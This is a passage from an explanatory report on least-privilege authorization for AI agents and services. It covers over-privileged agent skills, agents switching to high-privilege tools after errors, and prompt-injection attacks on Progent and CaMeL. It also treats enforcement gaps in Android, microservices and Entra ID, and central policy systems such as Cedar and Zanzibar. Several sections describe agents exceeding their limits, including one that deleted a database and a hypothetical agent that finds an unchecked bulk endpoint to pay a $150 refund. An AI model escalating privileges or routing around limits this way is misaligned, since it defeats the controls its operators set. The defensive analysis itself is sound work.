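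Some users might ask for a report to be sent to Telegram, so SkillScope judges each action in the context of a task. It maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts, picks out suspicious actions and generates requests that would trigger them. It then runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once without the suspicious action, and uses a language model to judge the results. The action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorize it, or if the task succeeds just as well without it.

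SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a hand-checked set of 200, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found over-privileged actions in 6,590, or about 10%. Some of the people who wrote these skills probably weren't malicious and just made their instructions too broad, such as by telling the agent to collect plenty of context.

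SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the action happens only when the user's request calls for it. In the 95 skills it had correctly flagged, this reduced the number of over-privileged actions across all test tasks from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues removed the actions instead, the skills completed only 144.

The rewritten skills depend on the agent following a written condition, such as "send the report to Telegram only if the user asks". Agents sometimes overlooked these conditions in long instructions, which explains some of the 54 remaining cases. In others, SkillScope had failed to separate the unwanted action from the rest of a script. A Progent rule or a sandbox that blocks Telegram would be more dependable, because neither relies on the model for enforcement.

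### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

If an agent always chose the weakest tool that could do the job, excess permissions would matter less. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios to test whether agents do this. Each scenario had a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. Any one of the six could complete the task.

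In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can use the normal registration tools or a tool that forces the entry through and skips every check. To see how agents handle setbacks, Yang and colleagues made each low-privilege tool fail on the first try with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The high-privilege tools worked on the first try. An agent failed the test if it used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before trying every low-privilege tool.

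Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also hit an error before it looked for a more powerful token.

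These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in everyday use, because real tools don't fail every time on the first attempt. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the test's reviewers discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tools had more privilege. This work therefore gives no clear guidance to an agent choosing between a customer's order history and a day's receipts.

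General safety training did not reliably help. One method reduced a Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate benchmark, but the model's use of excessive privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training evidently did not make the model more careful when carrying out permitted requests. Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry them before switching helped somewhat, but less after a tool had failed.

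Training models to choose low-privilege tools worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with low-privilege tools. The failure rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.02%, with little effect on its general knowledge or mathematics. The training and test scenarios were different, but in both, the low-privilege tools failed once and then worked, so the models may have partly learned that retrying works in this simulation. Even after training, Qwen3-8B used excessive privileges in more than a quarter of scenarios, so the shop would still need limits outside the model.

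### Hiding dangerous tools

One simple way to limit an agent's permissions is to withhold powerful tools until it needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a list of facts that must be established first, such as "the user has confirmed the recipient". The agent can see a risky tool only if using it is a step toward the goal and every fact on the tool's list has been established.

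The method also prefers safer routes by looking for the lowest total weight. Each step has a weight of 1 plus λ times its risk, where the risk is 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for irreversible actions. With the recommended λ of 2, a single irreversible step has a weight of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the method would instead choose a route of up to eight read-only steps if one led to the same goal.

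On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, agents never saw a risky tool without authorization, and attackers could not trick them into using one. Agents still completed the tasks that required risky tools. This protection depends on where the established facts come from. If the text of an email can set "the user has confirmed the recipient" to true, an attacker can defeat the defence by writing that in an email. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from using a visible tool with the wrong arguments.

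### Who approves more permissions

All of these systems sometimes have to give an agent more authority during a task. In Progent's example, the request to use Slack and the request to forward the inbox both come from emails. The approver has to work out which one the user wanted, and will probably see many harmless requests for each malicious one.

Progent can approve some expansions automatically, such as those for tools that only read trusted local data. SEAGENT makes the user's decision easier by showing the path the information took. But it also offers to "always allow this pattern", and a user who chooses this to avoid further questions creates a permanent exception. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. Even if the shop is right to let the agent open the gift receipts for one ticket, it might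 be wrong to leave that permission in place until spring.

Kim could approve ordinary expansions in the shop, but only within Kim's own limits. A refund above $500 would still have to go to a supervisor.

### Wrong rules and attackers who adapt

The solver in Progent can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it can't check whether either policy is right. If Kim's request is vague, the first policy may be too broad. In SEAGENT, a person or model might also mislabel a tool. SEAGENT allows any action that no policy matches, while Progent blocks unmatched calls, so a forgotten rule in Progent causes a visible failure.

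Even a narrowing can be harmful. Kim asks for a refund on ticket 5120 without giving the customer's number, so the first policy might allow a refund of up to $100 to anyone. After reading the ticket, the policy writer should restrict refunds to customer 4711, but hidden text in the ticket could cause the policy writer to restrict them to the attacker's account instead. The solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without approval. The shop could prevent this by taking the customer number from the ticket service instead of the model.

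Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner told the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, so the agent gave the attacker access even though it followed the planned steps exactly.

Shi and colleagues also tested attacks designed to defeat Progent, automatically approving every expansion of permissions. One attack included instructions for the policy writer to allow all tools, another included instructions to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used an automated search for effective wording. Attack success rose only marginally. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many other approaches, including a misleading narrowing of the policy.

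Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another, because the agent needs permission to book hotels anyway. Progent also doesn't check what an agent writes to its user. A customer's hidden text could make the refund agent tell Kim that head office had approved a $400 refund. Kim, who is allowed to refund up to $500, might then pay it by hand.

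## Why do services enforce the same rule differently?

The permissions the shop gives refund-agent limit it only where a program checks them. Several programs may have to enforce the same $100 refund limit. If one program's developers forget the check or write it differently, the agent can exceed the limit through that program, even if all the others are correct.

### The weakest route

Suppose the billing service has an endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) for refunds. It checks that the caller may issue refunds and that the amount is $100 or less. Last year the shop recalled a toaster and had to refund hundreds of customers at once, so a developer added a bulk endpoint that accepts a list of refunds. This endpoint checks that the caller may issue refunds but doesn't check the amounts, because a supervisor was going to approve the whole list beforehand. The bulk endpoint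 was still there after the recall ended. If refund-agent sends it a list containing a single refund of $4,000, the billing service will issue that refund.

A caller can perform an action if it can pass all the checks on any one route to that action. A request for a $4,000 refund fails the $100 check on the ordinary endpoint, but the bulk endpoint has no such check. The shop could require a supervisor's approval and a fraud check on the ordinary endpoint, but the refund would be no harder to get because the caller could still use the bulk endpoint.

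An action is therefore only as well protected as the least protected route to it, which may be one that nobody has thought of as a route. For example, the nightly job pays refunds from a spreadsheet, and the only check is whether the caller can save that spreadsheet. Complete mediation would require a proper check in that job as well as at both endpoints.

### The chance of at least one gap

Suppose the shop grows until 20 services can issue refunds, and each has an independent 2% chance of lacking the $100 check. The chance that all 20 have it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one lacks it is about 33%. To reduce that to 1%, the shop would have to cut each service's chance of lacking the check to about 1 in 2,000.

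Real mistakes are not independent. If all 20 teams copy the same example code, they will probably all be right or all be wrong. If they always are, the chance of any gap is 2%, but a gap in one service means a gap in every service. If no two services ever lack the check at the same time, the chance is 40%. The real chance is between these figures, because teams share some code and write the rest themselves. The risk also varies by service. The main refund endpoint gets plenty of attention, while a bulk endpoint left over from a recall gets very little, so its chance of lacking a check is probably well above 2%.

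### Comparing routes in Android

Android, Google's operating system for phones, has been useful for measuring such gaps. Its system services are programs that control Wi-Fi, phone calls, location and other functions for apps. Each service has many interfaces that apps can call, and most of the checks are in the services' own code.

In 2016, Shao, Ott and colleagues, in *Kratos*, presented a tool that searches this code for routes with different checks. It works as follows:

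1. Kratos lists the interfaces that apps can call, including those that Google left out of the public documentation.
2. It traces which functions each interface leads to, even through other services, and records the checks along the way. These may test the app's permissions, its user ID, its package name or whether it is running in the foreground.
3. It compares the interfaces two at a time. If two of them lead to the same function but have different checks, Kratos reports the pair.
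4. A person reads the code to decide whether the difference is real and whether an app could exploit it.

Kratos works without being given the correct rule, which is useful because nobody had a complete list of Android's rules. But this also means it can't find a check that is missing from every route.

In Android 4.4, for example, an app could change the phone's Wi-Fi settings through two interfaces. The first required permissions to see the Wi-Fi state, change it, and use internal connectivity functions. Android gives the last of these permissions only to system software, so ordinary apps could not use this interface. The second let an app send messages directly to the part of the service that manages Wi-Fi, and it required only the first two permissions. Both interfaces led to the same function, so ordinary apps could avoid the internal permission check by using the second.

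Shao and colleagues ran Kratos on six versions of Android, two of which phone makers and carriers had customised, and found inconsistent enforcement in all six. The table shows the inconsistencies that people confirmed by reading the code, and how many of them an ordinary app could exploit.

| Version | Services examined | Confirmed inconsistencies | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 4.4 | 70 | 16 | 8 |
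| Android 5.0 | 89 | 50 | 11 |
| Android 5.1 | 89 | 49 | 10 |
| Android M preview | 89 | 58 | 8 |
| HTC One (AT&T) | 85 | 20 | 8 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 (T-Mobile) | 159 | 102 | 10 |

There were 14 different exploitable flaws, many of them in more than one version. Among other things, they let an app without the proper permission end phone calls, crash the system software or route the phone's web traffic through a proxy. When the paper came out, Google had responded to 11 of the reports and rated all of these flaws as low severity.

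Fewer than one in five of the confirmed inconsistencies were exploitable. Some of the others could not be exploited because both routes required permissions that ordinary apps can't have. In other cases, the route with fewer checks required data that an app could get only by passing the missing check elsewhere. A difference between two routes therefore needs a closer look to establish whether it is a vulnerability.

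Eleven of the 14 flaws were in hidden interfaces, which Google had not intended app developers to use. An app could still call them through reflection, a Java feature that lets a running program find and call functions by name. Shao and colleagues suspected that hidden interfaces had received less scrutiny. The shop's bulk endpoint might be hidden in the same way, missing from the support staff's screens but open to any program that knows its address.

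### Copied functions and unwritten rules

The number of confirmed inconsistencies tripled between Android 4.4 and 5.0, while the number of services rose by about a quarter. Many of the new services seemed to duplicate existing ones. For example, Android 5.0 had three ways to end a phone call. The Telecom service required a permission reserved for the system, while the Telephony service required only a permission that ordinary apps can request. A component of the Telephony service also ended calls whenever it received a certain message, and it accepted that message from any app, so an app could end a call without any permission.

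Copies can also diverge when different companies maintain them. On the Samsung phone, two services had a function with the same name for setting how long the screen stays on. Samsung's version checked who was calling. Google's original did not, even though a comment in the code said that only the device administration software may call it, so callers could avoid Samsung's check by using Google's function. The weakness was in the original, although customised versions of Android often get the blame for security problems.

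That comment shows that a developer knew the rule and still didn't enforce it. Elsewhere, the developers seem not to have known the rule. Two functions in Android 5.0.1 let the caller find out whether a user has set a password or an unlock pattern. Neither has a check, and each contains the comment "Do we need a permissions check here?" If nobody has written down who may do what, each developer has to guess, and even careful guesses can lead to different checks.

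The shop's $100 limit may exist only in an email from the finance manager and in the billing service's code. A developer who adds refunds to another service might copy that code. If the finance manager then lowers the limit to $80, somebody has to remember to change the code in both services.

### Shared checks that some routes never call

Services can enforce a rule uniformly by sharing one check function, but only if every route calls it. Android already had such functions. Comments in its code described one function in the Activity Manager service as the only public entry point for checking permissions, and the other permission checks eventually called it. This made the checks uniform wherever developers used them, but some routes never called a check.

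A later study, *ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019), found the same problem in a newer version of Android, 7.1.1, using a tool that learns which checks usually go together. If 20 interfaces of a service contain check X, and 18 of these also contain check Y, then the rule "X implies Y" has a confidence of 18/20, or 90%. ACMiner reports the two interfaces without Y because the confidence is above its threshold of 85%. It compares interfaces only within the same service, on the theory that they have similar purposes, whereas Kratos also compares interfaces across services.

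ACMiner found authorization checks in 1,995 of the 4,004 interfaces to Android 7.1.1's system services and marked 246 as inconsistent. Gorski and colleagues examined these 246 by hand and found 28 security flaws. Ordinary apps could exploit 7 of the more serious ones, and preinstalled software could exploit another 12. Google had rated 2 as moderate severity by publication.

Many of the 28 were interfaces that left out a shared check. For example, two functions in the service that manages user accounts did nearly the same job, telling the caller whether a restriction applied to a given user. One began by calling a shared function that correctly tested for permission to manage users. The other skipped this call, so anyone using the phone could learn about restrictions on other people's accounts.

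Calling a shared function also doesn't help if it is the wrong one. Nine interfaces in the location service relied on a quick test of whether an app might be allowed to do something. The comment above the test included a warning that it was not a security check and listed the functions to use instead. A tenth interface used one of those functions, and ACMiner reported it as inconsistent with the others. Gorski and colleagues had to read the code to find that the error was in the other nine. Consistency is a useful clue to what developers intended, but every route can use the same check and still be unsafe.

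The 28 flaws amount to 1.4% of the interfaces with checks, which is close to the 2% assumed in the shop's calculation. The comparison is rough because ACMiner counted interfaces instead of services and couldn't find mistakes that all similar interfaces share, and because Gorski and colleagues counted the nine location interfaces as one flaw. The true rate for Android is therefore uncertain, but 2% is not a wildly pessimistic assumption.

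### Services that rely on each other's checks

Android's system services mostly share a programming language and come from one main developer. A company's services may have neither advantage. Many companies build applications from microservices, which are small programs that call each other over a network. Separate teams write and update them. One team may use Java and another Python, so their services can't simply call the same checking function.

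Microservices also pass requests along a chain, and any service in the chain could do the checking. Suppose the shop puts a gateway in front of its services to receive every outside request and forward it to the right place. The gateway's developers enforce the $100 limit there, so the billing team leaves it out. A year later, another team changes the stock-control program so that it calls the billing service directly to refund damaged deliveries. These requests don't pass through the gateway, so nothing enforces the limit for them, even though each team's decision was sensible given what it knew.

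*Smells and Refactorings for Microservices Security* (Ponce, Soldani and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 58 publications on security problems in microservices. It found warnings about services without access control in 25 publications and about services that outsiders can reach directly in 25, with some overlap between the two groups. Nineteen of the 58 contained warnings about applications that check authorization only at their edge. If the services behind a gateway accept whatever it sends them, the gateway can become a confused deputy, and an attacker who takes it over can misuse all of them. Most of the publications were blog posts, books and videos, so the counts measure how often practitioners mention each problem, not how often it occurs.

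### A general right in place of a specific one

A route's check can be too general. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Mall4cloud, an open-source application with about 6,000 GitHub stars. A user who wants to change roles, for example to developer, sends a request that passes through a gateway to a user-profile service and then to a user-management service.

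The profile service, written in Java, checks that the user has logged in and forwards the request. The management service, written in Python, checks the user's token and whether the user may change roles. Neither checks whether the user may have the requested role, so a user who may become a developer could become an administrator. A reviewer who looked at either service alone would see a check and might assume the other service handled the rest.

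The shop's billing service would make the same mistake if it checked only whether refund-agent may issue refunds. Li and colleagues found another example in Newbee Mall, an open-source online shop. The function that marks an order as paid checks that the order is awaiting payment, but not that it belongs to the user who sent the request, so any logged-in user could mark any unpaid order as paid. In the same file, the function that cancels an order does check who owns it.

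NEO, a tool that combines a language model with conventional program analysis, found both flaws. The model looks for sensitive operations by reading function names, comments and code. NEO then traces how a user's input could reach each operation, including through other services written in other languages. The model assesses whether the checks along each route test the right thing. A solver discards some routes that could never occur because their conditions contradict each other.

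NEO's model can infer from a function's name and purpose what the check ought to be, so NEO, unlike Kratos, doesn't need a second route for comparison. When Li and colleagues restricted NEO to standard sensitive operations, such as database and file access, it found only 14 flaws instead of 39. Most of the flaws therefore involved operations that were sensitive because of the application's purpose, such as changing roles or recording payments.

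NEO found 24 previously unknown flaws that gave users too much authority in 25 open-source applications, which together have 6.2 million lines of code in seven languages. In a test set of four of these applications with 20 verified flaws, it found 17, a recall of 85.0%. It also raised 4 false alarms, so 81.0% of its reports were correct. NEO itself had discovered two of the 20 flaws, which slightly inflates the recall. Without those two, it found 15 of 18, or 83%.

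Li and colleagues do not break the flaws down by cause, so their results can't show whether missing checks are more common than overly general ones. The applications also may not be typical of company software, because they include demonstration projects and research benchmarks, and one benchmark accounts for more than half of the code.

NEO's mistakes also show why these flaws are hard for people to find. Four of its 12 false alarms across all the applications were for operations whose checks were somewhere NEO couldn't inspect, such as a configuration file or an outside service. One of the flaws it missed arose because two programs handled the same web address differently, even though the developers had written only one rule for the page. The check compared the address exactly as the user had written it, but the software that delivered the request first removed an optional part. A user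 could therefore reach the protected page without triggering the check by slightly altering the address.

### An old interface to Entra ID

Companies often keep an old interface running after replacing it because customers' programs still depend on it. Each later improvement to the authorization checks then has to go into both interfaces, though few people may still be working on the old one.

The most serious recent example was in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts and their access to resources such as email, files and cloud systems. Each organisation has a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that an older programming interface, Azure AD Graph, did not properly check which tenant a token came from. The flaw involved a special kind of token that Microsoft's own services used to act for users when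 they called each other (Mollema, *One Token to rule them all*). Someone with such a token from one organisation could have acted as an administrator in almost any other. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Organisations can set central rules for access to their tenants through Conditional Access. These rules did not apply to the special tokens, so no setting could have protected a tenant. The old interface also kept no log of requests to read data, unlike its successor, Microsoft Graph. Changes to a tenant usually left a record, but they would have appeared to come from a real administrator.

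This fault was in token validation rather than in a list of permissions, but the same logic applies. Even if a company had set strict permissions and sign-in rules, a caller could have bypassed both through the old interface. Checking the token's audience would not have been enough, because the tokens were meant for this interface. The interface also had to check that the token came from the organisation whose data the caller wanted.

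Microsoft fixed the check worldwide on 17 July, three days after Mollema reported the flaw, and customers did not have to do anything. In August, it also stopped applications from obtaining these tokens for the old interface, so in effect only Microsoft's internal services could still get them. Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had exploited the flaw, but customers could not confirm this themselves because they had no log of reads.

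### Agents that try another route

Many gaps in ordinary software last for years without causing harm because employees use the buttons on their screens and conventional programs make the same calls every time. If an agent's call fails, the agent may find a gap by reading the documentation, trying another tool or writing a script that calls a service directly.

Suppose Kim asks the agent to refund $150 to a customer, which is within Kim's limit but above the agent's limit of $100. The ordinary endpoint rejects the request. The agent looks through the billing service's documentation, finds the bulk endpoint, which doesn't enforce the limit, and sends a list with one entry. The customer gets the money and Kim gets a message that the job is done. The limit has failed even though nobody attacked the shop and the agent has no reason to hide the bulk refund.

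Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The agent at PocketOS and several models that Yang and colleagues tested also turned to more powerful access after something failed.

This persistence makes an agent far more likely than an employee to find a service that lacks the check, even if the services are no worse than before. Suppose each of the 20 services offers a route to a large refund, and each has an independent 2% chance of lacking the check. An employee who tries one route and gives up has a 2% chance of getting past the limit. An agent that tries five has a 9.6% chance, and one that tries all 20 has a 33% chance.

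NEO shows that a language model can also search for gaps deliberately. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, it took an average of 1.6 hours and about $18 per application. It worked from source code, which an outside attacker may not have, but a company's coding agents usually do, and so does anyone who takes over one of them.

An agent should often try something else after a failure, so the shop can't solve this by telling it to stop at the first one. If the file store is busy, for example, the agent should look for the receipt in the customer's order history. It should stop only when the obstacle is a rule. A billing service can help by returning an error that says the refund is over the agent's limit and needs a supervisor, instead of a vague one that looks like a fault. An agent may still ignore that message, and if its request through the bulk endpoint succeeds, staff have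 no error to investigate because the $150 refund would look like an ordinary bulk payment in the billing log.

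## How does a central policy point close enforcement gaps?

With a central policy point, the shop writes its $100 refund limit once, and every program that can issue refunds gets its decisions from there. The programs no longer contain the rule, but they still have to pause each request and carry out the decision.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists three problems with keeping authorization rules in application code. Programmers easily get nested conditions wrong, for example by dropping a "not". Auditors have to read the code to find out who may do what. A change that affects the whole application, such as a new type of user, requires edits in several places, and each edit could introduce a mistake.

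### One refund, from request to decision

Kim opens ticket 5120 and asks the agent to refund the $40 kettle. With a central policy point, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program asks the billing service to pay $40 to customer 4711. Its token identifies refund-agent, Kim and ticket 5120.
2. The enforcement point, which is the part of the billing service that receives requests, validates the token. It then sends the decision point the principal (refund-agent), the action (issue a refund), the resource (ticket 5120) and the context (the amount, the payee and Kim's name).
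3. The decision point fetches the other facts that the rules need. The ticket service supplies the customer on ticket 5120, and the staff directory supplies Kim's own refund limit.
4. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns "allow".
5. The enforcement point lets the payment go ahead and logs the request and the decision. After a "deny", it would refuse the payment and log that.

The decision point can check the payee because it gets the customer from the ticket service, not from the agent. The ticket number must also come from the token, because a misled model could otherwise supply the number of another customer's ticket.

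*Authentication and Authorization in Microservice-Based Systems* (Barabanov and Makrushin, 2020) uses NIST's names for two more components. A policy information point supplies facts, as the ticket service and staff directory do here. A policy administration point is where people write, test and manage the rules.

### The $100 rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization rules, which AWS developed and uses in its own products. The shop could write its refund rules in Cedar like this, with amounts in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers:

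```
// Rule 1: refund-agent may refund up to $100
// to the customer on the ticket.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amountCents <= 10000 &&
  context.payee == resource.customer
};

// Rule 2: no refund may exceed the limit of
// the employee who asked for it.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
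)
when {
  context.amountCents > context.employee.limitCents
};
```

Cedar allows a request if it matches at least one "permit" rule and no "forbid" rule. The table shows four requests from refund-agent about ticket 5120. Kim's limit is $500 and the trainee's is $20.

| Request | Satisfies rule 1 (permit) | Satisfies rule 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to customer 4711, for Kim | Yes | No | Allow |
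| $150 to customer 4711, for Kim | No | No | Deny |
| $90 to a second customer, for Kim | No | No | Deny |
| $40 to customer 4711, for the trainee | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Cedar denies the $150 refund because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. This follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. The trainee's request satisfies the permission in rule 1, but the prohibition overrides it. Administrators can therefore use a "forbid" rule to set an upper limit that no later "permit" rule can override.

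Cedar's rules keep no running totals. If the shop wants to enforce its cap of 200 refunds a day in Cedar, other software has to count the refunds and put the count in the context.

### Three designs

The shop could put the decision point in a single remote service, copy the rules to a decision point beside each service, or check requests at a gateway.

With a remote decision service, every enforcement point, such as the billing service or the stock-control program, sends its authorization requests over the network to the same place. The programs can be written in different languages, and an administrator can change the rules without changing any of them. However, each check requires a network call, which adds a delay. Programs can avoid some of this delay by reusing earlier decisions, but Barabanov and Makrushin warn, as Saltzer and Schroeder did in 1975, that they may then apply outdated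 rules.

In the second design, administrators still write the rules centrally, but each service evaluates its own copy. The decision point is a library inside the service or a small program on the same machine. Barabanov and Makrushin describe a working system in which one component stores the rules, another collects the data they depend on, and a third distributes both to the libraries, which regularly fetch updates. Checks are fast because they need no network call, and Barabanov and Makrushin recommend this design for checks inside services. However, a copy can briefly be out of date, so one service may still allow $100 just after the finance manager lowers the limit to $80.

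The third design puts one enforcement point in front of many services. For agents, this is usually a gateway that receives every tool call, gets a decision and forwards only the calls that the rules allow. The gateway can get its decisions from either of the other two kinds of decision point. Developers can add a gateway without changing the services behind it, but it may not have enough information about their data to make detailed decisions. Barabanov and Makrushin also note that an operations team typically owns the gateway, so developers who need a new rule have to wait for that team.

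| Design | Conflicting rules | Missing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote decision service | Fixed in every program that uses it | Not fixed |
| Central rules, local decisions | Fixed once every copy is up to date | Not fixed |
| Gateway | Fixed for calls that pass through it | Fixed if callers cannot avoid it |

An agent system may need to enforce the same rule in several places, even with a gateway. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that separately maintain a gateway, a check in the agent's own software and a check in front of its tools. Someone changes a threshold in two of them and misses the third. The paper proposes writing one policy and having a compiler generate the settings for all three, so that they can't become inconsistent.

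### Conflicting rules and missing checks

Central rules keep services from making different decisions about the same request, but they have no effect where a service doesn't call the decision point. The shop's 20 services could all use the central rules and still be as likely as before to have a gap, because any of them might lack that call on some route. Kratos found routes like this in Android, and customers' central sign-in rules did not apply to the special tokens that the old Entra ID interface accepted.

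To fix missing checks, the shop has to put an enforcement point where no request can avoid it. The ordinary refund endpoint, the bulk endpoint and the nightly job all end by recording a payment in the billing database. If only one function can record payments, and it always gets an authorization decision first, the shop has one check to test instead of one for each route. The shop would have to remove the nightly job's direct access to the database and make sure no other program has it.

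A gateway needs similar protection. The agent must have no credentials that work directly at the billing service, and the billing service must reject calls that did not come through the gateway. Barabanov and Makrushin cite NIST's advice to use mutual authentication, in which both programs prove their identity, to stop anonymous callers from bypassing a gateway. They also recommend further checks inside the services, in case the gateway's decision is wrong.

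An enforcement point can also send a request that omits details needed for the decision. In the role-changing flaw that NEO found, the service checked whether a user could change roles but not which role the user wanted. Given the same request, a central decision point would have correctly confirmed that the user could change roles and still let the user become an administrator. Cedar can help because it lets developers write a schema that describes the data each kind of request should contain. If the shop's schema requires an amount and a payee for every refund, its software can reject any refund request that leaves them out.

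### Zanzibar, Google's central authorization service

The best-documented large central authorization system is Google's, which *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes. At the time, services including Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube used it to decide who could see or change what.

Zanzibar stores permissions as relation tuples, each of which records that a user, or a set of users, has some relation to an object. The notation is object#relation@user. If the shop used Zanzibar for its file store, it might have these two tuples (with names in place of Zanzibar's numerical user IDs):

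- `group:support#member@kim` records that Kim is a member of the support group.
- `folder:receipts#viewer@group:support#member` records that every member of the support group may view the receipts folder.

No tuple states that Kim may view the folder, so Zanzibar works this out by following the group. Let S be an object and a relation, such as folder:receipts#viewer. Without any further rules, the check for user U is:

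CHECK(U, S) = there is a tuple S@U, or there is a tuple S@U′ for which CHECK(U, U′) is true

Here U′ is itself an object and a relation, such as group:support#member. Groups can contain other groups, so a check may have to follow a long chain.

Each application can also define rules that derive one permission from another. One rule can make every editor of a document a viewer too, and another can let a document inherit the viewers of its folder. If the shop adds a receipt to a folder Kim can view, Kim can view the receipt at once without anyone creating a tuple for Kim and that receipt.

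### The "new enemy" problem

Google keeps copies of these permissions around the world so that checks are fast, but a copy can be slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem and give two examples with three users.

In one example, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's permissions. If a server has received Charlie's change but not Alice's, it will let Bob read the new documents. In another, Alice removes Bob from a single document, and Charlie then adds new text to it. If the server checks Bob against permissions from before the removal, Bob can read the new text even though he lost access before Charlie wrote it.

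Zanzibar keeps its permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives every change a timestamp. If one change leads to another, the later change never gets an earlier timestamp. Zanzibar evaluates each check against the permissions as they stood at one moment. This solves the problem in the first example, because a check that includes Charlie's move also includes Alice's removal of Bob from the folder.

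The second also needs a consistency token, which Google calls a "zookie". Suppose Alice removes Bob at 12:00 and Charlie saves the new text at 12:01:

1. Before saving the text, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with the current time, 12:01.
2. The application saves the zookie with the new version of the document.
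3. When Bob tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie with its request for a check.
4. Zanzibar must use permissions from 12:01 or later. These include Alice's change from 12:00, so it refuses.

The token only requires permission data at least as recent as the document's last edit, so Zanzibar can still use a nearby copy for most checks. In a sample week in December 2018, requests with tokens (called zookies) more than ten seconds old were about 100 times as common as those with newer ones. But an application must store and send the token correctly. If it sends none, Zanzibar chooses how old the data may be, and new content loses its protection.

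At the time, Zanzibar held more than 2 trillion tuples for hundreds of applications, with copies in over 30 locations. More than 10,000 servers handled over 10 million requests a second. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answered 95% of checks in under 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. In the sample week, the 95th percentile for the common type of check peaked at about 11 milliseconds, and the 99.9th percentile peaked at 93 milliseconds.

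The availability figure is less strict than it may seem. Google counted a check as successful if it took less than 5 seconds, or 15 seconds when it needed very recent data, and did not count checks from applications that exceeded their quotas. Still, Zanzibar showed that a company could send authorization checks for billions of users through a central service without making its products slow.

Relation tuples suit the shop's file store better than its refund limit because they record lasting relations between a person and an object, such as "Kim may view this folder." The refund amount changes with each request, so the shop would need something like Cedar for that part of the rule.

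### Proving that a rule does what it should

A mistake in a central rule affects every service that uses it, so it's worth checking the rules before release. Developers usually test examples, such as a $101 refund and a $4,000 refund. Cedar's designers left out features such as general loops, which makes it possible to check the rules against every possible request.

Suppose the shop wants to prove that refund-agent can never issue a refund above $100. Let a be the amount in cents, let L be the employee's limit, and let m be true when the payee is the customer on the ticket. For refund-agent, the two rules allow a refund exactly when:

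(a ≤ 10000 ∧ m) ∧ ¬(a > L)

To look for a violation, the analysis adds the condition a > 10000 and gives the whole formula to a solver. No number can be both at most 10,000 and more than 10,000, so the formula has no solution. This proves the property for every amount, ticket and employee.

Now suppose the shop recalls a toaster, and a developer adds a rule that lets any refund program refund a recall ticket. With r true for recall tickets, the formula becomes:

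((a ≤ 10000 ∧ m) ∨ r) ∧ ¬(a > L)

When the analysis adds the constraint a > 10000 this time, the solver finds a solution, such as a $150 refund on a recall ticket at Kim's request. The payee doesn't have to be the customer on the ticket. The developer sees this example before the rule takes effect and can limit the rule to the supervisor's account. In the shop's original code, the same mistake was in the bulk endpoint, which no one was checking.

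Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve such questions for their example applications. A shop could therefore run the analysis every time someone edits a rule.

The same method can compare an old set of rules with a new one, much as Progent does to tell whether a change narrows or expands permissions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with a single rule that lets users view their own photos and any public image. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view an image file, and nobody may view a private file. The tool reports that the new rules allow less than the old one, because the third rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. After the developer attaches the privacy condition to the second rule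 instead, the tool proves that the new rules are equivalent to the old one.

### Checking the decision point itself

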